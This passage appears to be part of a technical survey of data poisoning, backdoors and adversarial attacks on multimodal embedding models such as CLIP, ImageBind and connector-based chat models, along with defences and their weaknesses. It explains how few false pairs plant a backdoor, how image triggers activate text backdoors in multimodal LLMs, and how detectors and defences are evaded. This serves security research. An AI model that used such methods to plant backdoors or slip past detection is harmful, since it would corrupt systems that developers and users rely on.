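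This pull is far stronger than the pull on a true pair that the model has already learned. In the earlier example with a full CLIP batch and a τ of 0.01, the pull on a true pair was 0.007. A false caption that starts at a similarity of 0.10, like the unrelated texts in that example, gets a pull of almost 100, about 15,000 times as strong. This helps explain why a few false pairs can matter among millions of true ones.

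Training pulls a poisoned photograph toward its false caption less strongly once that caption ranks first, as it does with true pairs. The photograph should therefore end up about as close to its false caption as other photographs are to their true ones. A filter that looks for the unusually close matches typical of adversarial perturbations would probably miss it.

Training can also reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's, which helps the attacker little. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, addressed this by pairing the photograph with many different captions about the target. The model can then reduce the loss on all these pairs by moving the one image embedding, instead of moving each caption's embedding separately.

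An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding the same trigger to many different photographs and giving each one a caption about the same target. The trigger is the only thing these photographs have in common, so the image encoder learns to connect it with the target. In one backdoored model, adding the trigger to two random photographs raised their similarity from about 0.1 to 0.78.

### How few false pairs are enough

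Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on two sets of captioned images from the internet, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). They counted an attack as successful if the model chose the attacker's category out of the 1,000 in ImageNet.

| Attack | Dataset | False pairs | Share of the data (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | Conceptual Captions | 3 | 0.0001 | 40 |
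| One photograph | YFCC | 15 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| Backdoor | Conceptual Captions | 300 | 0.01 | 50 |

Training went through the data 30 times, so the three false pairs in the first row made up 90 of the 90 million pairs the model processed. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images. Each success rate comes from 32 trained models and could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, so the difference between the first two rows may be chance. Even with 1,500 false pairs, the backdoor worked less than 80% of the time, as Bai, Gao and colleagues note in *BadCLIP* (2023).

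To attack a single photograph, the attacker must know in advance which one to target, because the false pairs contain it. A backdoor doesn't require this knowledge, but the attacker must be able to add the trigger to the input later.

In the backdoor experiments, the number of false pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least up to 3 million pairs. With 300 false pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it weakened only after the dataset reached about a million pairs. Carlini and Terzis did not test a dataset as large as CLIP's own, which is more than 100 times larger than their largest.

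Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked on some with 5 million, and worked consistently on those with 30 million.

A backdoor can affect some uses of a model but not others. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work when the model compared images with category texts but fail when they trained a new classifier on the image embeddings. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) warns of the reverse, where a backdoor planted through images affects systems that reuse the image encoder but not scoring against text queries. A developer who tests only one of these uses may miss a backdoor that works in the other.

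### Poisoning through captions and search queries

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) found that the image and text encoders are both vulnerable to poisoning, but in different ways. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) focused on the text. They improved the false captions used against single photographs and planted backdoors with the trigger in the text instead of the image.

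Ordinary captions about the target are imperfect because they also describe other things. A caption about a basketball hoop beside a farmhouse also moves a photograph's embedding towards farmhouses. ToxicTextCLIP selects captions whose other details fit the target and uses a text generator to produce more of them. Suitable captions are scarce. In a collection of a million captions, more than half of ImageNet's categories had fewer than 30 suitable ones.

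Yao and colleagues trained CLIP models on a million image-caption pairs each from Conceptual Captions and YFCC. They attacked 24 photographs with 35 false captions each. On Conceptual Captions, the attack succeeded for 23 of the 24, compared with 15 for an older method. On YFCC, it succeeded for 22, compared with 16.

The text backdoors were meant to make any search containing the trigger return a picture of a boat. On the Conceptual Captions model, a boat ranked first in 92.7% of searches with a trigger word and 98.7% with a trigger sentence, compared with 0.4% without an attack. The trigger word needed only about 100 false pairs. On YFCC, the rates were 70.6% for the word and 79.1% for the sentence.

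The Conceptual Captions model classified 33.4% of ordinary images correctly without poisoning and between 32.0% and 34.7% with it. The YFCC model's accuracy fell from 11.0% to as low as 9.0%. Both models were small compared with OpenAI's CLIP, so the results may not carry over to a stronger model.

A text trigger works only if it appears in the query, so someone has to type it or the attacker has to get it into text that software adds to users' searches.

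### Matching images with new captions during training

Dataset cleaning usually removes duplicates and obvious errors, but Carlini and Terzis argue that such filters were not designed to stop an attacker. Several later defences instead try to separate false pairs during training.

RoCLIP periodically pairs each image with the most similar caption from a random pool instead of its own. A dog photograph with a false caption about basketball should then get a caption about a dog. SafeCLIP sorts image-caption pairs into safe and risky groups and matches images with captions only in the safe group. Both methods rely on a model that is still learning, so they can make mistakes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that SafeCLIP put more than 70% of the clean pairs in the risky group when 0.5%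 of the data was poisoned.

Their own method, OTCCLIP, compares regions of an image with individual words instead of comparing one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption. If region u and word v have a similarity of sᵤᵥ, matching them costs 1 − sᵤᵥ. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to match all the regions with all the words:

minimum over T of Σᵤᵥ Tᵤᵥ (1 − sᵤᵥ)

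Tᵤᵥ is the amount of region u assigned to word v. Every region must use up its full share and every word must receive its full share, so no part of the caption can go unmatched. A further term, omitted here, makes the calculation faster.

For example, suppose an image has two equal regions, a dog and some grass. A correct match between a region and a word has a similarity of 0.8, and a wrong one 0.1. The words "dog" and "grass" are at a distance of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.20 from the image. The words "basketball" and "grass" are at a distance of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55, because the dog has to be matched with "basketball". OTCCLIP gives each image the closest caption from a pool of 10,000.

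Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested the defences on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, 0.5% of them poisoned, using one attack on single images and four image backdoors. The last two columns give average accuracy on ten datasets, the first when images are classified by comparing them with category texts and the second when a new classifier is trained on the embeddings. All figures are percentages.

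| Training | Single-image attack | Four backdoors | Accuracy with texts | Accuracy with a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 71.0–99.3 | 10.4 | 48.8 |
| RoCLIP | 56.3 | 5.3–26.3 | 9.3 | 54.7 |
| SafeCLIP | 6.3 | 0–5.5 | 11.7 | 51.3 |
| OTCCLIP | 0 | 0–0.3 | 13.1 | 56.7 |

OTCCLIP stopped nearly all the attacks and improved accuracy. But every figure for the single-image attack is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that only 16 targets were tested. If so, a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. On the smaller MSCOCO dataset, 6.3% of the single-image attacks still succeeded against OTCCLIP. All the models were also poor at matching images with category texts, so the table doesn't show whether the defence would reduce accuracy in a good model. OTCCLIP also needs extra computation, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues say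 could limit its use on very large datasets.

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP looked much weaker when the captions were better. Yao and colleagues tested both methods and CleanCLIP, which repairs a model after training, on the Conceptual Captions model. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, older method | 62.5 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 45.8 |
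| Single image, ToxicTextCLIP | 95.8 | 70.8 | 64.2 | 75.0 |
| Trigger word, random captions | 72.1 | 37.9 | 13.6 | 66.7 |
| Trigger word, ToxicTextCLIP | 92.7 | 48.2 | 29.7 | 90.7 |
| Trigger sentence, random captions | 64.4 | 57.8 | 20.2 | 56.3 |
| Trigger sentence, ToxicTextCLIP | 98.7 | 91.2 | 61.0 | 86.6 |

SafeCLIP was the best of the three in every row, but it let through most of the single-image attacks that used ToxicTextCLIP. Neither paper tested OTCCLIP against ToxicTextCLIP, so OTCCLIP's near-perfect results apply only to older attacks with triggers in images.

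### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer who already has a poisoned model may prefer repairing it to training a new one. *CleanCLIP* (2023) does this by fine-tuning on clean pairs. Besides matching images with texts, it trains each encoder separately on its own modality, which is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target. After Yao and colleagues made ten passes through 100,000 clean pairs, the trigger word still worked 90.7% of the time.

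The loss suggests why clean data may have so little effect. The trigger never appears in clean pairs, so training on them doesn't directly penalize the link. The model has also already learned most true pairs, so they produce small gradients and the weights change little. Similarly, perturbations computed on a public encoder can survive light fine-tuning.

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) describes EftCLIP, a method that tries to find the trigger before fine-tuning. It compares the objects that a poisoned CLIP model detects in a picture with those found by a separate program that divides pictures into regions. An object that only CLIP detects may come from a trigger. The method then fine-tunes the model on clean pairs selected mainly from the affected categories.

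In four tests, EftCLIP detected the trigger in 87% to 90% of poisoned samples. Hossain and colleagues used 100,000 pairs to repair a model trained on 3 million, and 250,000 to repair one trained on 400 million. The method detects a mismatch inside a picture, so it wouldn't find a trigger that exists only in text.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished CLIP model

An attacker can also fine-tune an already trained model directly, rather than wait for someone to train on poisoned data. BadEncoder, a 2022 attack, fine-tunes the image encoder of a trained CLIP model so that images with a trigger get embeddings similar to those of the target.

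Bai and colleagues leave the encoders unchanged and attack prompt learning, a way to adapt CLIP to a new task with little training. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a dog". Prompt learning replaces "A photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images. In BadCLIP, a small network produces these vectors separately for each image. The vectors improve classification on ordinary images, but when the trigger is present, they shift the embeddings of the category texts so that the image best matches the attacker's target category.

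The network and the trigger learn together by minimising

−log p(true category | x) − log p(target | x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

averaged over the training images. Here x is an ordinary image and δ is the trigger, with a budget of 4/255. The first term keeps the model useful and the second plants the backdoor.

With 16 labelled images per category, the backdoor worked on 99.5% of triggered images, averaged over 11 datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images was 79.6%, compared with 80.5% for a similar method without a backdoor and 69.3% for CLIP without prompt learning. A customer who bought this adaptation would see accuracy rise by about ten percentage points and have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

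The backdoor also worked on 99.0% of images from categories that weren't in the training data. When Bai and colleagues used the same learned vectors for every image, the success rate fell to 2.2% on new categories but was still 95.3% on the original ones. The backdoor therefore generalises because it changes the text embeddings along with the image embedding.

The table compares the data and training each route needs. The first row uses 1,000 categories and the others use STL10, a photo dataset with ten, so the first row's success rate isn't directly comparable with the rest.

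| Route | Data from the attacker | Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning from scratch | 300 false pairs | the victim trains the whole model, about 100 GPU-hours | 50 |
| BadEncoder | 50,000 additional images | the attacker fine-tunes the image encoder | 99.96 |
| BadEncoder | 1,000 additional images | the attacker fine-tunes the image encoder | 17.4 |
| BadCLIP | 16 labelled images per category | the attacker trains a small prompt network and the trigger | 98.6 |

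BadEncoder also depended on having similar images. It succeeded 92.5% of the time with 5,000 additional images from STL10, but 11.5% of the time with 5,000 pictures of house numbers, which is close to the 10% expected by chance.

BadCLIP needs far less computation than training from scratch. In the ImageNet test, it made 13 passes over 8,000 images, so the model processed about 100,000 images, hundreds of times fewer than the 90 million pairs processed in the Conceptual Captions test. But an attacker who poisons a public dataset does no training, because the victim trains the model. That attacker has to get the false pairs into the dataset. A BadCLIP attacker has to persuade a customer to use the finished prompt network.

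Two older defences did not stop BadCLIP. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small patch that would make the model assign any image to one category, and it found nothing suspicious. Another method removed neurons that react strongly to small changes in the input, but removing enough of them to eliminate the backdoor substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Discarding the prompt network would remove this backdoor completely, since CLIP's own weights are unchanged. But a developer would first have to suspect the network, and would lose the accuracy it adds.

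### Detecting a backdoor in a text encoder

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned encoder often can't inspect its training data. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) presents AMDET, a method for detecting text backdoors in the finished weights without prior knowledge of the trigger or its target.

AMDET uses a side effect of text triggers. A text encoder produces one vector for each token, and in normal text these vectors differ. When a trigger is present, the other tokens draw most of their information from it, so their vectors become similar. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was typically around 0.8.

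AMDET searches for such a trigger by inserting an artificial vector at the start of ordinary sentences and adjusting it by gradient descent. It looks for a vector that makes all the tokens alike, moves the sentence's embedding away from its normal position, and has a different effect on a trusted reference model. Searching for a vector avoids trying every combination of words.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found vectors with a similar effect even in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which they treat as free of planted backdoors. They measured how the loss changes around each vector to tell these natural weak points from planted backdoors. The loss tended to form a smooth, symmetrical basin around planted backdoors and to vary irregularly around natural weak points.

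AMDET was tested on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones. Each scan averaged about five and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card. The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over two kinds of backdoor.

| Model | Backdoored models found | Flagged models that were backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91 | 88 |
| LongCLIP, for longer texts | 96 | 88 |
| SigLIP | 79 | 100 |

The last column depends on half the test models being backdoored. In one of the CLIP tests, AMDET found 91.7% of the backdoored models but also flagged 13.3% of the clean ones. If only one shared model in 100 had a backdoor, AMDET would flag about 14 clean models for each backdoored one it caught, so a flag would be a reason to investigate a model but wouldn't prove an attack.

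AMDET also worked against an attacker who knew about it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained backdoored models with an extra penalty for making tokens alike, and AMDET still detected about 97% of these models at the strongest setting. All the backdoors in these experiments used a fixed text trigger that worked on any sentence, so the results don't cover triggers that vary between inputs or appear in images.

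### From a text trigger to an image

A backdoor planted through one modality may also be triggered through another. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this backdoor infection and demonstrate it in chat models that accept images. They start with a language model that has a text backdoor, which makes it refuse a request or give a hostile answer when it reads a certain word. They then alter an image until it has the same effect without the word in the text.

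An image can activate a backdoor whose trigger is a word because the language model receives images and text as one sequence of vectors. The attack changes the image so that one or more of its vectors come close to t, the vector of the trigger word. If the language model reacts to t wherever it appears, the image activates the backdoor.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that such an image exists if the model ignores where t appears and the image encoder is invertible, meaning that for any sequence of vectors there is an image that produces it. Real encoders generally aren't invertible, so the attack has to use gradient steps to search for an approximate match.

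They planted text backdoors in 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, using 16 combinations of trigger and behaviour for each. They scored the results with a ratio:

(success with the altered image − rate without a trigger) / (success with the text trigger − rate without a trigger)

A score of 1 means the image worked as well as the original word. Most scores were above zero and some were above 1. The paper also reports an increase in success of up to 330% for an attack on Gemma 3. Such ratios can be large because the text trigger is weak. If a behaviour appears 10% of the time without a trigger, 20% with the word and 43% with the image, the score is 3.3, even though the image fails 57% of the time.

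Finding a suitable image was harder than one might expect from these scores. In a separate test on eight backdoored models, Wang, Yang and colleagues tried to alter 100 real photographs for each model in at most 500 steps. They succeeded with all 100 on the largest LLaVA model, 83 on a small InternVL model and 48 on a smaller one. They succeeded with only four on each of two other models and with none on the remaining three.

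When the attack worked, it required little computation, because it needs gradients only from the image encoder and the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. On the largest LLaVA model, each step took about 22 times less computation than a step of an attack through the whole model.

The shared space here is the language model's input space, which differs from the space in which CLIP compares finished embeddings. The attacker has to know the model's weights and the original trigger, and the experiments covered only the text-to-image direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose defending against the attack with architectures that keep image and text vectors apart and connect them through separate attention layers. Their preliminary tests suggest that this helps, though it may reduce a model's accuracy.

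Newer embedders such as EmbeddingGemma 2 also process images, sounds and text in one transformer, so they could have a similar weakness, but these experiments did not include any embedders.

### Backdoors in systems that use ImageBind

A related attack targets the connector, the small network that converts an encoder's output into vectors for a language model. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned the connectors of PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, two chat systems built on ImageBind. They did not poison the encoder or the language model.

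They trained the connector to treat a small region of ImageBind's space as a signal for a chosen answer, using one example from a single modality and 49 variants of it. They then perturbed inputs from other modalities until their embeddings reached the centre of that region. The attack combines a backdoor with the input perturbations described earlier.

The attack succeeded up to 99.9% of the time within the poisoned modality and more than 95% for most combinations of different modalities. Ordinary inputs never produced the chosen answer in the tests, and normal performance fell by at most 1.4%. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that existing defences couldn't remove the backdoor without substantially damaging the system.

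An attacker with ImageBind's weights can already make a clean system misdescribe a picture. The poisoned connector also lets the attacker control the answer, which can be unrelated to what the embedding normally means. The attacker has to send a matching text prompt with the altered input.

### What this means for audio encoders

None of these experiments poisoned the training data of CLAP, AudioCLIP or ImageBind's own encoders, so they don't measure how often such an attack succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues mention a backdoor study that included audio-visual speech recognition, but such a model doesn't provide a shared embedding space.

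Poisoning should still work on audio-text models, because they train with much the same loss as CLIP. Audio datasets are smaller, so 300 false pairs would make up 0.23% of the first CLAP model's data. If the number of false pairs matters more than their share, the smaller dataset should change the risk little, though a person might find the false pairs more easily. CLAP starts from encoders that already handle sound and language, which could make it more or less resistant than a CLIP model trained from scratch.

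ImageBind could inherit a backdoor from OpenCLIP's encoders without any poisoned audio. If the backdoor made OpenCLIP place photographs containing the trigger close to the word "dog", ImageBind would do the same, and might also match those photographs to the sound of barking.

Torp and colleagues report that developers use public CLAP models to filter datasets and improve training captions, as well as to process sound. A backdoored CLAP model could therefore let false audio-text pairs into the next model's training data.

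### How ordinary fine-tuning can disturb alignment

Fine-tuning can weaken the match between modalities even by accident. If a developer retrains only the image encoder, the text embeddings don't change, and the new image embeddings may no longer match them.

The earlier three-number example shows how this can go unnoticed. The photograph of a dog had the embedding (6, 3, 2) and matched "dog" with a similarity of 0.98. If retraining reverses the sign of the first two numbers in every image embedding, all similarities between images stay the same, so an image-only search works as before. But the dog photograph, now at (−6, −3, 2), has a similarity of −0.73 to "dog" and 0.49 to "piano".

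Real fine-tuning is unlikely to be this extreme, but it can measurably reduce accuracy. Bai and colleagues report that CoOp, a prompt-learning method with no backdoor, raised average accuracy on the categories it trained on from 69.3% to 82.7% but lowered it on other categories from 74.2% to 63.2%. AudioCLIP's final training stage, described earlier, nearly halved its ImageNet accuracy.

Neither result shows the effect of retraining one encoder alone. CoOp leaves both encoders unchanged and learns only the words around each category name, and AudioCLIP's final stage trains all three encoders at once.

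## Defences and what they cost

A defence against altered inputs is useful only if it preserves accuracy on unaltered inputs and keeps working once attackers know about it. Many published defences stop attacks designed without them in mind, but far fewer have been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence.

Researchers usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that a system classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. High robust accuracy can mean either that the defence works or that the attack was poor.

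Query-bank normalisation suppresses hubs, CleanCLIP tries to remove backdoors, and closing the modality gap helps against random noise. Developers can protect a system from a photograph or recording altered to match one target by cleaning the input, correcting its embedding or retraining the encoder.

### Compressing the image

A perturbation is a precise pattern, so light processing can disrupt it while leaving the picture recognisable. Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people barely notice. They compressed perturbed ImageNet pictures before encoding them, then repeated the test with an attack adapted to the compression. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's label, with the average similarity to the target in brackets.

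| Attack | ImageBind (%) | AudioCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no compression | 100 (0.77) | 100 (0.50) |
| Ordinary, with compression | 5 (0.17) | 27 (0.07) |
| Adapted, no compression | 72 (0.36) | 98 (0.23) |
| Adapted, with compression | 88 (0.40) | 94 (0.21) |

Compression was a nearly complete defence for ImageBind only when the attacker had not accounted for it. Pictures adapted to compression fooled ImageBind more often with the defence than without it.

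The attacker's match with the target fell from 0.77 to 0.40, but that still exceeds the 0.29 of ImageBind's true pairs, so it is enough to fool a classifier. Image generators respond better to close matches and may benefit more from compression as a defence, but this test covered only classification. The attacks also ran for just 200 steps, and longer ones might have achieved a closer match.

### Comparing an image with altered copies

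A detector can use the same fragility to flag suspicious images. An ordinary photograph keeps nearly the same embedding when someone flips, blurs or compresses it, whereas an adversarial image tends to lose its false match. Zhang and colleagues applied six such changes to 100 images and measured how similar each copy's embedding was to the original's. The table gives the averages.

| Image | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
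|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary attack | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Attack adapted to JPEG | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The reported spread of these values gives a rough idea of how well a detector would work on ImageBind. If the values are normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.65 would catch about 98% of the ordinary attacks and flag almost no clean images. A cut-off of 0.83 would miss about 29% of the adapted attacks and flag about 23% of clean images, which is too many false alarms for a busy service.

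The attack had adapted those images to JPEG compression but did not target the detector. An attacker who also targeted the detector might evade it more often.

### Redrawing the image and taking a vote

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, clean an image by passing it through a generative model. Their best version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the image to a short code, adds random noise to the code and redraws the image from it. Ten passes give ten slightly different pictures, and the system returns the most common answer:

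answer = most frequent of h(f(G(x′, r₁))), …, h(f(G(x′, r₁₀)))

Here G redraws the altered image x′ using random noise rᵢ, f is the encoder and h is the downstream system.

They tested the method on altered pictures that Zhang and colleagues had released before the defence existed. BindDiffusion generated new pictures from the ImageBind embeddings, and a separate classifier labelled them. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures for which the classifier's top label was correct, and the percentage for which it was the attacker's.

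| Cleaning method | Correct, no attack | Correct, after attack | Attacker's label, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0 | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 37 | 25 | 0 |
| Blurring | 29 | 26 | 0 |
| Random shift, rotation or stretch | 36 | 32 | 0 |
| One VAE pass | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Ten VAE passes and a vote | 46 | 43 | 0 |
| Ten passes through a diffusion model and a vote | 45 | 34 | 0 |

Every method in the table removed the attacker's object, so an attack that ignores the cleaning step is easy to disrupt. The methods differ in how often they bring back the right object. Most of the VAE's advantage seems to come from voting over ten attempts, since a single pass did worse than JPEG compression or a random shift. The simpler methods weren't given the same ten attempts and vote, so the comparison can't show that redrawing an image works better than shifting it.

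The defence improved accuracy on unaltered images, but voting adds a lot of computation. The supplement to *Breaking the Illusion* puts the VAE's extra computation at 2.3% of the original system's, but this excludes the repeated work. By the formula above, the encoder and the downstream system have to process all ten pictures, so the whole process takes about ten times as much computation.

Voting also requires answers that a system can count. In the image test, the vote chose among labels for ten generated pictures, but it wouldn't determine which picture a generator should show. For written descriptions, Akbarian and colleagues found that one pass did about as well as several.

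They also tried an adaptive attack that had access to the VAE. Without the VAE, attacks usually reached a similarity of 0.8 to the target in fewer than 1,000 steps. With it, none reached that level in 3,000 steps, and most stayed below 0.19.

This is encouraging, but the researchers attribute it to the VAE disrupting the gradients the attack follows. A gradient attack can fail for that reason even when a successful perturbation exists, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check. The paper's discussion of related work also describes a weaker attacker who can't optimise through the cleaning model.

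### CLIPure and a misleading test

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, try to correct an image's embedding without changing the image. CLIPure-Cos is meant to bring the embedding closer, in ten steps, to that of an empty phrase, "a photo of a." CLIPure-Diff moves the embedding towards more typical ones, using a component of DALL-E 2 that models ordinary image embeddings.

In the original results, CLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet was zero at a budget of 4/255, while CLIPure-Diff reached 65.0% and CLIPure-Cos 72.6%. CLIPure-Cos also raised clean accuracy from 74.9% to 76.3%.

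According to an appendix to the paper, the test was faulty because the software didn't compute gradients through the correction steps, so the attack couldn't take the defence into account properly. CLIPure-Diff's score on photographs of cars had already looked odd, because it rose from 65.9% at a budget of 2/255 to 66.3% at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a thorough attack can't do worse with the larger budget.

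Zhang, Bi and colleagues then used Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, on 13 datasets at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.5 | 3.6 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 73.5 | 3.6 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 71.1 | 59.3 |

CLIPure-Cos gave no protection. CLIPure-Diff resisted this attack, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.1% against an attack designed for defences that obscure gradients. CLIPure-Diff may therefore help against an attacker who can only send queries, but not against one who knows the model and the defence.

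The failure of CLIPure-Cos has a simple geometric cause. Let a be the image embedding and b the embedding of the empty phrase, both of length 1, and let c be their cosine similarity. The gradient that increases the similarity is

b − ca

This is at right angles to a. CLIPure-Cos multiplies it by 30, so the step swamps the original vector and the embedding turns to point almost along b − ca. Scaled to length 1, that direction is

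n = (b − ca)/√(1 − c²)

The gradient at n is

b − (b · n)n = b − (b − ca) = ca

The second step therefore turns the embedding back towards a. After ten correction steps, an even number, the embedding is close to where it started, which explains why both accuracy figures match those of unprotected CLIP.

### COLA and the category texts

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, propose a defence called COLA, which uses the category texts as a guide. A language model writes descriptions of each category. COLA finds the 256 directions that capture most of the variation in their embeddings, and discards the part of the image embedding u that lies outside them:

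Π(u) = UUᵀu

The columns of U are the 256 directions. COLA also makes four cropped, flipped or resized copies of the image. It uses optimal transport, the matching method in OTCCLIP, to compare the original and the copies with the descriptions, and picks the category whose descriptions match them most closely.

At an attack budget of 1/255, COLA raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.1% to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. On nine other datasets, it raised average robust accuracy from 2.4% to 46.2%. At a budget of 4/255, that average was 24.6% with COLA. The paper's text gives a lead of more than 50 percentage points over an earlier defence on three of the datasets at 4/255, but its table shows leads of 6 to 11 points. Processing ImageNet took 28 minutes with COLA and 10 minutes without it.

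The projection can't do much by itself. If a text embedding v lies entirely within the 256 directions, then

Π(u) · v = u · v

Rescaling the projected embedding to length 1 multiplies its similarity to every text within the 256 directions by the same number, so the ranking of those texts stays the same. An image altered to match "A photo of a piano" would still match it. Real descriptions don't lie entirely within the 256 directions, so the projection has some effect, but in COLA's own tests it added at most just over three points on ImageNet and its variants. The five views and the many descriptions therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. As with JPEG compression, a perturbation computed for one exact image may stop working after the image is cropped or resized.

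The attacks in these tests were built with full access to CLIP but did not target COLA, and Zhu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. COLA also needs a list of categories, so it can't protect a captioner or an image generator. Sawai and Zhou list both COLA and CLIPure as defences that don't cover such systems.

### What attackers know in other tests

Many defences that work while a model is in use assume that the attacker doesn't know about them. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adds noise meant to counteract the perturbation, explicitly assumes an attacker who has full access to the model's weights but doesn't know that the user has a defence. Under those conditions, the method raised robust accuracy by 52.4 points at 1/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

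*ATAC* (2025) corrects embeddings using altered copies of the image, and reports "nontrivial robustness" to adaptive attacks. It also identifies a flaw in common untargeted attacks that the defence can exploit, so a good score on a standard test may partly reflect a weak attack. The paper reports that ATAC still outperformed other defences when that flaw was removed.

Testing a defence only against small perturbations can also make it look stronger than it is. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that an older defence, which combines predictions for several transformed copies of the input, had slightly better clean accuracy than CLIP. The defence's robust accuracy was in single digits by 4/255 and near zero at 16/255, the perturbation budget that Zhang and colleagues used for many of their attacks on ImageBind.

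### Training the encoder on altered images

Adversarial fine-tuning builds the defence into the encoder's weights. A white-box attacker uses those weights to compute gradients, so the attack automatically takes the defence into account. This makes the results easier to trust than those of an add-on defence tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

TeCoA, from 2022, was the first method of this kind for CLIP, according to *Backdoor as Probe* (2026). It trains on labelled images. For each image, it searches for the perturbation that does the most harm, then adjusts the encoder so that the altered image still matches the text for its true category. For one image x, the loss is

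max over δ of −log p(true category | x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Robust CLIP, from 2024, needs neither labels nor texts. Its training method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, f₀, and trains a new encoder, f, to minimise

max over δ of |f(x + δ) − f₀(x)|², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The new encoder should therefore give the altered image the embedding that the old encoder gave the unaltered one.

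That choice of reference point lets existing systems keep working. For any embedding v of length 1,

|f(x + δ) · v − f₀(x) · v| ≤ |f(x + δ) − f₀(x)|

If the distance on the right is small, the altered image has nearly the same similarity to v as the original image had before retraining. The vector v could be the embedding of a category text, an item in a search index or a sound. Captioners and image generators also receive vectors close to those they were trained on. The bound covers unaltered images too, because δ = 0 is one of the permitted changes. A developer can therefore replace the image encoder and keep everything else.

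TeCoA does not guarantee this. It trains the encoder to match the true category better than the other training categories, so the rest of the embedding can drift.

The original tests in *CLIPure* included both methods. The fault in those tests doesn't affect the results for these two, because neither has a correction step for gradients to pass through. Both models were trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

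| Model | 13 other datasets, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| Robust CLIP | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

TeCoA lost no accuracy on clean ImageNet images but lost almost 19 points on the other datasets. Robust CLIP lost 12 points on those datasets, as one would expect if it preserves more of the original embedding space. On photographs of cars, CLIP scored 77.9%, Robust CLIP 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%. On satellite images, however, CLIP scored 62.6% and Robust CLIP 18.3%, which was below TeCoA. Training embeddings to stay close to the originals on ImageNet photographs evidently doesn't keep them close on very different images.

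The protection also depends on the model and its training. Zhu and colleagues tested smaller TeCoA and FARE models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet. At 4/255, average robust accuracy across nine datasets was about 5% for TeCoA and 2% for FARE. *CLIPure* later tested both methods with Square Attack and reports similarly low robust accuracy, but also almost the same clean accuracy as plain CLIP. That is hard to reconcile with the clean accuracy losses in the table above, so the later test may not have used the fine-tuned models.

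All these figures measure how often an encoder still assigns the right label under attack. A targeted attack has to do more than cause a wrong label, so these encoders may resist realignment better than the figures suggest. A direct test would measure how close an altered image can come to a chosen text.

### LORE: limiting the drift on clean images

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE* that FARE's training could be unstable early on, and that large perturbation budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255 sharply reduced clean accuracy. Adding a fixed penalty for moving clean embeddings helped but considerably reduced robustness.

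LORE keeps FARE's objective and adds a limit on how far each clean embedding may move:

|f(x) − f₀(x)|² ≤ ρ|f₀(x)|²

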